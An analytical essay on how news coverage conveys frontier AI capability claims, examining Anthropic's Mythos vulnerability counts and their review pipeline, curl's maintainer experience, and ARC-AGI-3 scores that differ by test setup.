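# How National Press Coverage Shapes Public Understanding of Frontier AI Capability Claims

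## Capability claims and the news that carries them

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) describe their newest models in figures, such as a test score or a count of errors found, and most people learn of these figures from the news. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), a statement of 7 April, for example, the American company Anthropic wrote that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had already found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic did not release the model to the public, but gave access to eleven partner organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software.

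People without access to Claude Mythos Preview could not inspect the flaws it had found, because over 99% were still unpatched and Anthropic withheld the details, as *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) explains. Most readers therefore had to rely on the company's word, as reported by journalists.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are *frontier labs*, companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. People disagree about where the frontier begins. California's 2025 law sets the threshold at more than 10^26 operations in training, according to a guide by the law firm Orrick, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines frontier AI by its capabilities, with no computing threshold. The second definition suits the study of news better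 because the figure in a headline usually concerns what a model did.

A *capability claim* is a public statement, usually with a figure, about what an AI model can do, such as "Mythos Preview has found thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written for policymakers by an international group of experts, defines capabilities in its glossary as the tasks a system can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions". Those conditions are easy to leave out. A model that succeeds with certain tools, or after many attempts, may fail without them, so a claim that omits the conditions is incomplete.

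A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software that an attacker could use. The vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview found include a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Anthropic says an attacker could use it to crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to the machine.

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test tasks that researchers use to score and compare models. Anthropic cited one such set of cybersecurity tasks, CyberGym, to show how far Mythos Preview stood ahead of the company's next-best model. Unlike a benchmark score, the count of vulnerabilities has no known total, because nobody knows how many flaws the software contains. Carlini and colleagues explained that they turned to real software because the model had come close to the top of the existing benchmarks, which could no longer measure it well. As models improve, labs have a reason to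 move from scores to counts of real-world feats, and outsiders find those counts harder to compare.

A *wire story* is a report that a news agency writes and many outlets republish. *Anthropic touts AI cybersecurity project with Big Tech partners* (Singh and Dastin, 2026) is a Reuters wire story about the Mythos announcement. The Star in Malaysia printed it, ARY News in Pakistan (2026) ran it under the same headline, and so did the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026), in a shorter version. All three contain the same sentence, in which Anthropic said the model had found "thousands" of major vulnerabilities. Anthropic had called the operating systems and browsers "major" and the flaws "high-severity". The change is small and arguably helps lay readers, but a single newsroom made it and it reached readers in three countries.

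*Framing* is the choice of which aspects of a subject to stress, which influences how readers see it. Paganoni and Becerra (2026), in *Reframing Datafication*, take the idea from the communication scholar Robert Entman, who in 1993 described it as selecting parts of a perceived reality and making them more salient. Headlines about Anthropic's Mythos model framed the news differently. Reuters put the partnership with big technology companies first, Axios stressed the danger in *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), and Bloomberg Law stressed the company's precautions in *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026). None of these headlines is false, but a person who read only one would understand the event differently from a person who read another.

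*Agenda-setting* is the influence of news on which subjects people and politicians consider important. The term comes from a 1972 article by Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw, which *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) cites for the way news stories select what counts as news. Someone who had never thought about old flaws in web browsers might, after a week of stories about Mythos, name them as a problem the government should address. That would be agenda-setting even if that person had no opinion on whether Anthropic had behaved well.

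### From a company's figure to government action

A capability claim can travel in four steps. A company publishes a figure, journalists report it, the public forms beliefs about it, and governments act. In the Mythos case, the first and last steps came within two weeks of each other. BNN Bloomberg (2026) reported by 20 April that White House officials had held talks with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and that the government planned to give major federal agencies a version of the model. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and the chair of the Federal Reserve, Jerome Powell, had briefed the heads of large banks on the model's potential risks. American software shares had fallen on 9 April, two days after the launch.

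This order of events does not show that the news caused the official response. Anthropic had been discussing the model with the US government before it published anything, so officials may have acted on what the company told them in private. Falling share prices reflect traders' expectations, so they do not show what the public believed. Coverage also began before the company's announcement. Singh and Dastin noted that shares of cybersecurity firms had dropped sharply after the magazine Fortune reported in March that Anthropic was testing the model. The sequence is best used to identify where to look for evidence.

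Detail can be lost at each step, and some may be lost before any journalist is involved. On 7 April Anthropic published a general announcement and a long technical post. The announcement describes three of the flaws as examples. One was a 16-year-old vulnerability in FFmpeg, which many other programs use to handle video, and Anthropic stressed that automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching it. In the technical post, Carlini and colleagues added that this flaw was not of critical severity and that an attacker would probably struggle to exploit it, which a reporter working only from the announcement would have missed.

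In the technical post, Carlini and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, also acknowledged that their silence about unrepaired flaws made some of their claims "difficult to verify". As a partial remedy, they published cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from documents describing the flaws, and promised to release the documents after the software makers had had time for repairs. Anyone can then check a document against its hash to confirm that Anthropic already had that description in April. But reporters could not use the hashes in April to judge whether a flaw was serious.

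Companies and governments also shape coverage. Companies decide what to publish, when, and whom to make available for interview. Axios' story drew on an interview with Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, and included a claim missing from the written announcement, that the model could find "tens of thousands" of vulnerabilities. When reporters learned that Bessent and Powell had met the bankers, they covered the meeting as a story in its own right. This gave readers another reason to take Anthropic's claim seriously, although a briefing does not verify the company's count of flaws.

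Researchers have found similar patterns in AI news at large. Paganoni and Becerra analysed 836 articles in English and 826 in Spanish and concluded that prominent technology leaders often shape the story of AI as a threat to humanity. Their main example is the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training powerful systems, which they say arguably reflected a push for the industry to regulate itself. That reading is open to challenge, because a non-profit, the Future of Life Institute, organised the letter, and the letter asked companies to stop work. The evidence about governments is broader. Sanguinetti's *The coverage of AI in the news media* (2025) cites separate studies of Germany and China, two very different media systems, that found public discussion of AI in line with the government's industrial strategy.

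### What researchers have measured

Sanguinetti's article is a scoping review, a survey of a research field that follows fixed rules for finding and sorting studies. Sanguinetti searched two large academic databases in March 2025, added ten articles found by other means, removed duplicates, and screened the remaining 305. The review includes 55 of them, all published in peer-reviewed journals between 2020 and 2025. Most are content analyses, in which researchers code each article in a defined sample of news by fixed rules and count the results. The field is young and has grown quickly, helped by the launch of OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Two of the studies compared the six months before and after that launch, and in both, the number of articles about AI rose about sixfold.

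The research concentrates on the United States and Britain. Of the 55 studies, 23 deal only with English-language media, mostly large American and British outlets such as The New York Times and The Guardian, and 31 include at least one of the two countries. Fourteen deal only with other countries, and ten compare countries or regions. Piper and Pearman, writing in October 2026, used a stricter standard and counted only one earlier large-scale comparison across cultures. Their own study covers North America, China, India and the Middle East, but all twelve of its news organisations publish in English, and most people in three of those regions follow the news in other languages.

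Sanguinetti's review generally finds that coverage leans positive and treats AI largely as a business subject, with more criticism as the technology spread. The conclusions that can be drawn from it are limited because it used English search terms and left out books and conference papers, although computer scientists publish much of their work at conferences. It also closed more than a year before the Mythos announcement.

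Few of the 55 studies connect what the news contained with what readers came to believe. Sanguinetti lists this among the main gaps in the field, and several of the reviewed researchers had called for such work. Research on public opinion has a similar gap. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, gathered 251 studies of public attitudes to AI. Nearly 60% relied on surveys, and only 3.2%, about eight studies, analysed news media. Part of that imbalance arises because Sanguinetti searched for studies of the media, while Biały and colleagues searched for studies of attitudes. But a study that covered both subjects had a fair chance of turning up in either search, so the small number found in both reviews suggests that few existed by early 2025.

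Little more is known about the causes inside the newsroom. Sanguinetti identifies one exception, a Canadian project in which researchers surveyed journalists who write about AI and also analysed their articles. Without more such work, researchers can see that an article repeats a company's figure but can only guess whether the reporter lacked time, expertise or an independent source.

For capability claims, the largest gap in the research is that content analysts have coded the tone of AI news, its topics and the people it quotes, but have seldom asked whether anyone checked a particular figure before it was published. Sanguinetti's scheme for extracting information from the 55 studies has entries for tone, themes and frames, and the actors involved, but none for accuracy. Piper and Pearman had two AI models read each of 12,924 articles and record the moral of the story, its keywords, its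 sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and the industries it mentioned. In the statistical part of their study, Paganoni and Becerra kept only the nouns. That is a sensible way to find out what an article is about, but it removes every number, along with verbs such as "said" and "confirmed" that would show whose authority the number rested on.

The Reuters sentence about Mythos illustrates the difficulty. An analyst would correctly code its topic as cybersecurity, its source as a company and, quite possibly, its tone as neutral. These codes would not distinguish the sentence from one whose author had asked an outside expert to examine the evidence. The Reuters sentence attributes the claim properly and puts "thousands" in quotation marks, but readers learn from it only who made the claim.

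Part of the reason is probably the labor involved. A machine can sort thousands of articles by tone, but to judge whether a reporter checked a figure, someone has to find the company's original document and compare it with the article, one claim at a time. Results on tone can't replace that work, because an article can be alarmed or calm whether or not anyone carefully tested the number it relies on.

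## Vulnerability counts and what they count

Since claiming "thousands" of vulnerabilities in April, Anthropic has published figures for most of the steps between a model first flagging a possible vulnerability and a repaired program, so outsiders can now compare the claim with a fuller record. The count changes a great deal from one step to the next, and different parties assess the vulnerabilities at different steps.

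### From candidate finding to patch

A *candidate finding* is a possible vulnerability that a model has reported and no person has yet checked. Carlini and colleagues described how Anthropic's searches produce these findings. The model first ranks a project's files from 1 to 5 by how likely they are to hold interesting bugs. Copies of the model then each read one file and run the program to test for suspected bugs. A final copy is given each bug report and asked to confirm that it is "real and interesting", but the finding remains a candidate until a person checks it.

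Anthropic concentrated at first on errors in how programs handle memory, partly because a standard tool can detect them while the program runs. All 112 bugs that an earlier Claude model found in the Firefox browser proved real. Such a tool doesn't detect flaws in a program's logic, such as a faulty login check, so a high success rate with memory errors may not carry over to them.

Human review comes next. Anthropic (2026) says on its public dashboard that it has engaged six outside security firms to reproduce each issue, decide whether the bug is real, rate its severity and write a report for the software's maintainers. Maintainers are the people, often volunteers, who look after an open-source program (one whose code anyone may read and reuse). A *confirmed finding* is a candidate that human reviewers have judged to be a real vulnerability. Anthropic's own category, "confirmed valid", is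 a little wider because it includes bugs that someone else had already reported and bugs that the maintainers will probably never fix, for instance because the affected code is rarely reachable.

Up to three parties then rate severity as low, medium, high or critical. Anthropic's glossary, *About this dashboard* (2026), distinguishes the rating Claude gives at the start, the rating a security firm gives during review, and the rating a maintainer gives, usually in a published security notice. These ratings can differ widely. The maintainers of curl, a free data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices, rated one flaw "Low" in curl's *CVE-2026-10536* and explained that it arises only with options that hardly anyone uses. Spain's national cybersecurity institute scored the same flaw 9.8 out of 10, or critical, in INCIBE's *CVE-2026-10536* (2026). Mythos had nothing to do with this flaw,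 but the example shows that "high-severity" means little unless the reader knows who assigned the rating.

When Anthropic "discloses" a finding, it tells the software's maintainers about it. Coopersmith (2026) explained this in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* to other security specialists, who might have taken the word to mean publication. The maintainers then write a patch, and Anthropic counts the flaw as patched if the fix arrives after its report. Users are not protected until they install the patch.

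These are the dashboard's totals for flaws of every severity, as Anthropic first gave them on 22 May and as they stood in November.

| Stage | Who judges | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate findings | Claude | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed | Outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Judged valid | Outside security firms | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | Outside security firms | 467 | 1,862 |
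| Reported to maintainers without review | Claude | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Patched | Maintainers | 97 | 629 |

### The April claim and its 198 reviews

Anthropic made the April claim with two degrees of certainty on the same day. Its announcement stated the "thousands" as fact. In the technical post, Carlini and colleagues wrote that they could not be certain the flaws were high or critical in severity. Human reviewers had by then checked 198 reports, agreeing exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% and coming within one level in 98%. If those results held for the remaining findings, Carlini and colleagues wrote, Anthropic would have over a thousand more critical vulnerabilities and thousands more high ones.

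The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* criticized Anthropic's reliance on 198 reviewed reports. The criticism is fair in that readers of the announcement could not have known that "thousands" was an extrapolation. But the size of the sample matters less than how it was chosen. Anthropic sent the most severe bugs to the reviewers first, so the sample is a poor guide to the rest. Had Anthropic picked 198 reports at random from the whole list, the 89% would be accurate to within about four and a half percentage points, which is ample for a claim as loose as "thousands".

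Six weeks later, reviewers had confirmed a larger sample of 1,587 flaws that the model had rated high or critical. They kept 1,094 of these, or 69%, in those two classes. That rate was twenty points lower than April's, even though the test was more lenient, since a flaw downgraded from critical to high still counted as agreement. The early agreement did not last, unless the April sample contained many flaws that the model had rated medium or low.

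### Two counts in May

The update of 22 May contained two counts. The first, the headline figure, was more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in software belonging to Anthropic's partners. Anthropic credited the finds in its opening lines to itself and about 50 partners, but further down to the partners alone. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and considered the model's false-alarm rate better than that of human testers. Ten thousand flaws across fifty partners averages 200 each, which fits Anthropic's remark that most had found hundreds. Anthropic did not say how many of the flaws a person had checked or how many the partners had fixed.

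The second count came from Anthropic's own scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects, and here the company gave the stages. Mythos Preview produced 23,019 candidate findings and estimated that 6,202 of them were high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all of them from the outside firms, had assessed 1,752 of the 6,202. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real, and 1,094 (62.4%) to be both real and of high or critical severity. From these figures Anthropic projected that the scan had already turned up "nearly 3,900" high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities:

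6,202 × 1,094 / 1,752 ≈ 3,873

Reviewers had confirmed 1,094 of that total. The rest, about 2,780, is a forecast that assumes the 4,450 findings they had not reached would pass at the same rate. If the unreviewed findings passed at half that rate, the total would be nearer 2,500. It would reach two thousand if about one in five passed. So "thousands" was a reasonable forecast for open-source software in May, although human reviewers had confirmed only about one thousand.

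The projection assumes that the reviewed findings resemble the others, but Anthropic did not explain how it chose which of the 6,202 to send for review first. If the firms began with the critical findings or the best-documented ones, reviewers will probably confirm a smaller share of the rest, and 3,900 is too high. The projection could also be too low, because it leaves out any serious flaw that the model underrated.

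The sample was clearly lopsided relative to the full 23,019 findings. The firms had reviewed 1,900 findings of all severities, roughly 1,750 of which the model had rated high or critical. That was more than a quarter of the findings in that group, but under 1% of the nearly 17,000 rated medium or low. The 90.8% success rate on Anthropic's dashboard in May is therefore very little evidence about the larger group. Even specialists confused the stages. Cimpanu (2026), in *Mythos found thousands of critical bugs*, wrote that Anthropic expected the 1,500-odd confirmed flaws to become as many as 3,900, although the first number covers real flaws of any severity and the second only severe ones.

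### Why so few patches

By 22 May Anthropic had reported 530 flaws of high or critical severity to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them, about 14%. Anthropic had sent 175 of the 530 without human review, on Claude's rating alone. The security specialist Bruce Schneier saw "something fishy" in the data and remarked that almost none of the flaws had a patch. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he also objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. But the low patch rate could reflect an early count, slow maintainers or weak findings, and these have very different implications for the claim.

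Anthropic's first explanation for the low patch count was that it was still early. Its policy gave maintainers 90 days before publication, and many reports were only weeks old. Anthropic also said it was probably missing some patches, since maintainers sometimes fix flaws without announcing them. The company said severe bugs took two weeks on average to patch, but an average taken that early can include only the bugs that maintainers fixed quickly.

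Time explains part of the gap. For flaws of all severities, the patched share rose from 6% in May (97 of 1,596) to 12% in November (629 of 5,087). Many of the 5,087 were recent, which holds the percentage down, but maintainers had had the 1,596 from May for more than five months. Even if all 629 patches fixed flaws from the May group, they would cover only 39% of it. Anthropic has since removed some duplicate reports, and unannounced fixes would raise the figure a little, but a large share of the May reports seems to have had no patch long after the 90 days ran out.

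There is good evidence that maintainers are overloaded. Some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Unlike most open-source projects, curl has a full-time lead developer, Daniel Stenberg. Even so, *curl up 2026 summary* (Stenberg, 2026) describes a security team receiving more than one report a day, twice the 2025 rate, and a workload that had begun to worry Stenberg's family. In July, curl's maintainers stopped accepting vulnerability reports for the whole month and found it a great relief (Stenberg, 2026, *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*). Companies that repair their own code move much faster. Anthropic's customers had used another Claude model to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic later announced $35 million in credits for organisations that help open-source projects with such work (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*).

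The number of patches would also be low if the findings were weak, since a busy maintainer has little reason to hurry over a flaw that can hardly hurt anyone. By November maintainers had responded to 3,635 of the 5,087 reports, roughly six times as many as they had patched. Some of those replies presumably meant that the maintainer planned to fix the flaw, and others that the maintainer didn't think it mattered. Anthropic counts both as "acknowledged", so the dashboard doesn't show how much of the gap comes from overload and how much from findings that maintainers considered trivial.

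### VulnCheck's objections

VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, has followed Project Glasswing since its first weeks. Its researcher Patrick Garrity began with the public catalogue of known flaws, where each entry has a CVE identifier. By mid-April, according to VulnCheck, 75 entries mentioned Anthropic, 40 credited its researchers and one was explicitly a product of the project. These low counts are weak evidence on their own against the claim of "thousands", because flaws usually enter the catalogue when their details become public, and Anthropic had said that over 99% of the flaws found were still unpatched and secret.

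Garrity's later checks used Anthropic's ledger, a list the company keeps alongside the dashboard, with one coded entry for each finding it has reported or plans to report. In June, Garrity counted 27 fixed flaws in the ledger (*Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*), while Anthropic had announced 88 published security notices. Ten findings had passed the 90-day deadline without publication. Garrity also estimated that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to work through its candidates at the pace so far. The backlog has grown since. From May to November, the list of candidates grew by about 14,900 and the number of reports by about 3,500.

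Around the start of September, after Anthropic had updated the ledger, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, still found only 202 fixed flaws there, compared with 421 on the dashboard. Part of this gap is probably deliberate, since Anthropic's policy at the time was to withhold full details for about 45 days after a patch so that users could install it. Nobody outside the company can check whether the delay accounts for all 219 missing flaws.

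Garrity also noticed that the ledger held more withdrawn or duplicate findings (247) than fixed ones, and therefore doubted that over 90% of the reviewed findings could be real. This objection is weaker, because Anthropic withdraws entries for several reasons, and a flaw can still be real if someone else already knew of it or if an edit to the record created a new entry. But the already-known bugs mean that the success rate overstates how many *new* flaws the model found. In 18 other cases, maintainers had fixed the flaw before Anthropic told them about it.

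Among the flaws in the ledger with severity ratings from both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. The comparison covers a selected group, because maintainers mainly rate flaws for which they publish a notice. Maintainers are not neutral judges of their own software, but the security firms, which had no software of their own to defend, marked down many of Claude's ratings too. Garrity also complained that Anthropic does not publish the factors behind each rating, so outsiders cannot trace the cause of the gap.

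### Curl: five findings, then forty-five

The curl project offers the closest public view of what happens when maintainers check a batch of findings. In May someone with access to Mythos Preview scanned curl's 178,000 lines of code and sent the project a report listing five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026) points out in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that the AI itself had confirmed them. Curl's security team spent some hours on the five and accepted one, of low severity. Three were false alarms about behaviour that curl's documentation already described, and the other was an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty bugs that were not classed as vulnerabilities, and hardly any of these were false alarms.

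Stenberg concluded that the excitement over Mythos had been "primarily marketing", while allowing that this was one project and that the model might do better elsewhere. There was reason to expect few findings, because other AI tools had already prompted two to three hundred fixes in curl over the preceding months, catching the easy bugs first. Even so, curl's next release fixed 18 vulnerabilities, four medium and 14 low severity, according to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl*. The scan's single accepted finding was therefore a poor measure of how many flaws curl contained.

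In September, an Anthropic researcher using the company's newer scanning service reported a flaw in curl. The maintainers confirmed it within hours and rated it high severity, their first such rating since 2023. They brought the next release forward because of it.

On 5 November, the same service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once. Anthropic's analysis had rated one of them medium severity and 44 low. Stenberg reported in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers accepted five, all as low severity. They classed 36 as ordinary bugs, decided three were not bugs at all, and found one plainly wrong. Curl had recently raised its bar for calling something a vulnerability, which accounts for some of the rejections. Stenberg praised the quality of the reports but said they used the word "vulnerability" too readily.

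Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) identified a real defect, and five (11%) identified a vulnerability by the maintainers' standard. The 91% is close to the success rate that Anthropic publishes for its reviewed findings. This may be a coincidence, since the security firms mostly reviewed findings rated severe and these 45 were minor. But a firm that counts any real bug, even one the maintainers are unlikely to fix, can arrive at a rate above 90% for findings that maintainers would mostly file as routine repairs.

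### What Anthropic's record settles and leaves open

Anthropic's published record shows that its models have found a large number of real flaws. By 2 November, maintainers and other outside bodies had issued 733 identifiers for them, 230 in the CVE catalogue and 503 on the code-hosting site GitHub, with some flaws carrying both. The published entries include serious flaws in OpenSSL, FreeBSD and the Linux kernel, which many other systems depend on. Each of the ledger's 7,349 entries carries a hash, like the ones Anthropic published in April, so the company cannot quietly rewrite a finding before it becomes public. The company also corrects its totals, three of which fell between October and November after it discovered that many reported findings were duplicates.

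The record is less useful for judging Mythos Preview itself. Anthropic's November totals include findings from other Claude models and date back to November 2025, whereas in May it credited the open-source scan to Mythos Preview alone. The growth from 23,019 to 37,966 candidates therefore cannot be credited to Mythos Preview, and a news report that compares the two figures should mention that the totals cover different things.

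Reports sent without human review are a larger gap. In April Carlini and colleagues wrote that contractors validated every report before it went out, and promised to announce any relaxation of this check in advance. In May Anthropic said maintainers had asked for the unreviewed reports. By November it was also skipping review in other circumstances, and 63% of all the reports it had sent were unreviewed. Anthropic's policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, still describes its reports as "generally" reviewed and confirmed by a human researcher. Anthropic warns that the unreviewed reports may include false positives but does not estimate how many. The November count excludes curl's batch of 45, which arrived three days later.

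More of the record should become public in 2027. For flaws that Anthropic reports from 1 January, the policy shortens the usual wait before publication from 90 days to 30 for high and critical flaws and to 45 for the rest, so outsiders will be able to test Anthropic's severity ratings sooner. However, the dashboard and the ledger cover only open-source software, and neither includes the partners' ten thousand flaws, the headline figure of the May update.

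## Benchmark scores, cost figures and their missing conditions

Benchmark scores are easier to check than counts of vulnerabilities, because anyone with the tasks and access to the model can run the test again. But scores can also depend on the test setup, so one model can have two very different scores on the same benchmark, both correct. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one.

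### How ARC Prize scores a model

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games that come without instructions, so players must work out the rules and goal by trying things. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that the AI researcher François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded in 2024, made the benchmark. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the foundation tried the games on about 500 members of the public before launch. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed that level. A model scores well by finishing levels in few actions compared with that baseline.

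A percentage on ARC-AGI-3 therefore measures efficiency, not the share of correct answers. ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, but in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI estimated from the official gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48%. OpenAI had a reason to bring this up, because it was explaining a poor result of its own. Still, the two figures are compatible, because a person can finish a game and take far more actions than the median player. A reader who sees a model's 70% next to a human 100% will probably conclude that the model plays worse than most people, which the figures don't support.

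The choice of games also affects the score. ARC Prize has made 25 of them public, according to The Decoder, a news site about AI, and companies can practise on those. The foundation uses hidden games for its main scores. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), its report on the previous year's competition, explains that a model may do well on public tasks because its training data included similar ones. The hidden tasks are not completely secret, since ARC Prize has to send them to a company's servers to test its model. It requires companies to agree not to keep the tasks, and it concedes that some may leak over time.

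The foundation then connects the model to the games through software, often called a harness, that sends the model each screen and returns its next move to the game. The harness is the main part of the *test setup*, which is the tools, instructions and number of attempts a model gets on a benchmark. By default, ARC Prize does not let the model run code or search the web. Its standard setup is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes down. The adapted setup uses the memory features that the model's developer has designed.

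### Where the thirty points come from

The adapted setup came out of a dispute. In July 2026 an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% on the hidden games. The score puzzled OpenAI, given what the model could do elsewhere, so the company looked at how the standard software handled the model's memory. The software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the software also dropped the oldest parts of that record.

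OpenAI then switched on two settings that it uses in its own products, one that keeps the reasoning between moves and one that summarises old material instead of deleting it. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. The official score of 7.8% came from the hidden games, so a reporter who compared it with the 38.3% would have made a threefold gain look nearly fivefold.

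ARC Prize had explained the low scores of earlier models differently. In *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, it reported that models most often failed by noticing a local effect, such as a button rotating an object, but misunderstanding how the game worked. OpenAI blamed much of this sort of confusion on the software. According to The Decoder, the foundation replied that a standardised setup without any company's special settings makes comparisons fair.

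A common setup is the only way to compare companies on equal terms, and ARC Prize believes that a truly general AI should be able to cope with it. But OpenAI's customers use the model with its memory switched on, so the adapted score is closer to what they will experience. ARC Prize now runs both setups and says it will label which one produced each score.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, scored 99.9% with the adapter, and much of that gain must come from the newer model. The adapter supplies memory but does not solve puzzles, and the same two settings had raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score only to 38.3%. But the adapter mattered more than the amount of reasoning. Astra scored 96.7% on the adapted setup with reasoning effort set to "none", and 62.7% on the standard setup at maximum effort.

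Other setups go further and make it harder to separate a model's performance from that of its tools. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a setup that let it write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote its own programs to find routes, fight and predict the patrols. The human testers had no such help, and ARC Prize describes the results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

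The setup can even determine which company is ahead. The scores below come from ARC Prize's *Results* and from *ARC Prize 2026*, a report by Faisal (2026) published on the Pakistani technology site Paktechstan.

| Model | Developer | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google DeepMind | 49.8% | 97.5% |
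| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 81.2% | 97.7% |

With the adapted setups, GPT-6.2 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.2 by about two points. With the standard setup, Fable 5.2 leads by about eleven.

The progress is still large. When ARC Prize launched the benchmark in March 2026, The Decoder reported that every frontier model scored below 1%. On the standard setup alone, the scores of OpenAI's models rose from 0.4% (GPT-5.5) to 7.8% in July, 62.7% in September and 70.3% in November.

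### What the news reports gave

GPT-6 Astra's launch in September gives the clearest view of how reporters handled the two scores, because TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes the outlet's own mistake. OpenAI wrote in its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model "saatura­tes ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score", without specifying the setup. ARC Prize published both scores the same day. TNW's first story still compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% without mentioning that Astra's score came from the adapted setup and Sol's from the standard one. According to TNW, many others did the same.

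That comparison makes Astra look about thirteen times as good as Sol. On the standard setup, Astra scores 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, a factor of eight. With memory switched on for both models, the factor is under three, although this comparison is rough because Sol's 38.3% comes from the public games.

The error is easy to make from ARC Prize's own results table, which lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6 and 99.95% for GPT-6 in a single ARC-AGI-3 column. A reporter who copied both numbers would have reproduced the mismatch.

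Some early reports gave both the standard score and the higher one. On 3 September, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) led with the standard score, and its full headline in the trade magazine R&D World also gave the condition for the higher one. The New Stack, a site for software developers, ran the two figures side by side the day after the launch. In late October, EconoTimes (2026) put both scores in a headline and said there that the setups differed.

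A single figure appeared again in coverage of the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra. On 18 November the Brazilian site TecStudio reported the model's 100% score in the headline and summary of *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) without naming the setup in either, though it did warn that users were reporting faults with the model. In early December Faisal gave both of the model's scores and made the gap between them a theme of the story. These reports come from technology and business sites, and general newspapers may have done better or worse.

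According to TNW, OpenAI used the 99.9% score to declare the era of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn and do whatever people can. ARC Prize called Astra's result a major milestone but said it was not claiming that the model was AGI, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, which the real world often lacks.

### One run, or the best of several

ARC Prize's policy is to use a single run instead of averaging several. It tested GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort on each setup. On the adapted setup, the scores ranged from 96.7% to 99.9%, with the best at the third-highest level, called "high". On the standard setup, Astra scored 35.2% with no reasoning and 17.5% with a little. With one run per level, nobody can tell how much of these differences is due to chance.

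The headline score of 99.9% is therefore the best of six. TNW reported that the draft announcement OpenAI sent to journalists before the launch gave the figure as 98.6%. That matches Astra's score at maximum effort, so OpenAI may have replaced one effort level with a better one. The 1.3-point difference hardly matters in itself, but it shows that a company can choose among several true scores after seeing them all.

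Other figures changed besides ARC-AGI-3. TNW reports that Emily Forlini of Fortune compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post and found five changed numbers. Astra's hallucination rate, a measure of how often the model makes things up, went from 4.2% to 2% and back. The score of Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, fell from 87.8% to 78% and then settled at 83%. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a hacking benchmark doubled to 11.5%, a result that turned out to come from an effort level OpenAI does not sell.

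Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy call it "benchmaxxing" when a company reruns a test under different conditions until its score improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI gave Fortune a more innocent explanation, that scores often shift in the last hours before a launch because the model version, its settings and the grading are still changing. Two of Anthropic's scores on a health benchmark also went up, so not every change favoured OpenAI. Whichever explanation is right, a figure that a journalist copies at noon may be out of date by evening.

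ARC Prize's stated policy is that no run on the hidden games may cost more than $10,000, yet each of the twelve Astra runs it published cost over $17,000. The policy evidently no longer matches the foundation's practice.

### DeepSeek's six million dollars

Cost figures depend on their conditions at least as much as scores do. For comparison with Astra's bill, ARC Prize estimated the cost of a person playing one of its games in two ways. It came to about $12.78 based on what ARC Prize paid its testers, and 0.067 cents based only on the energy a human brain uses, priced as electricity. The first estimate is about 19,000 times the second.

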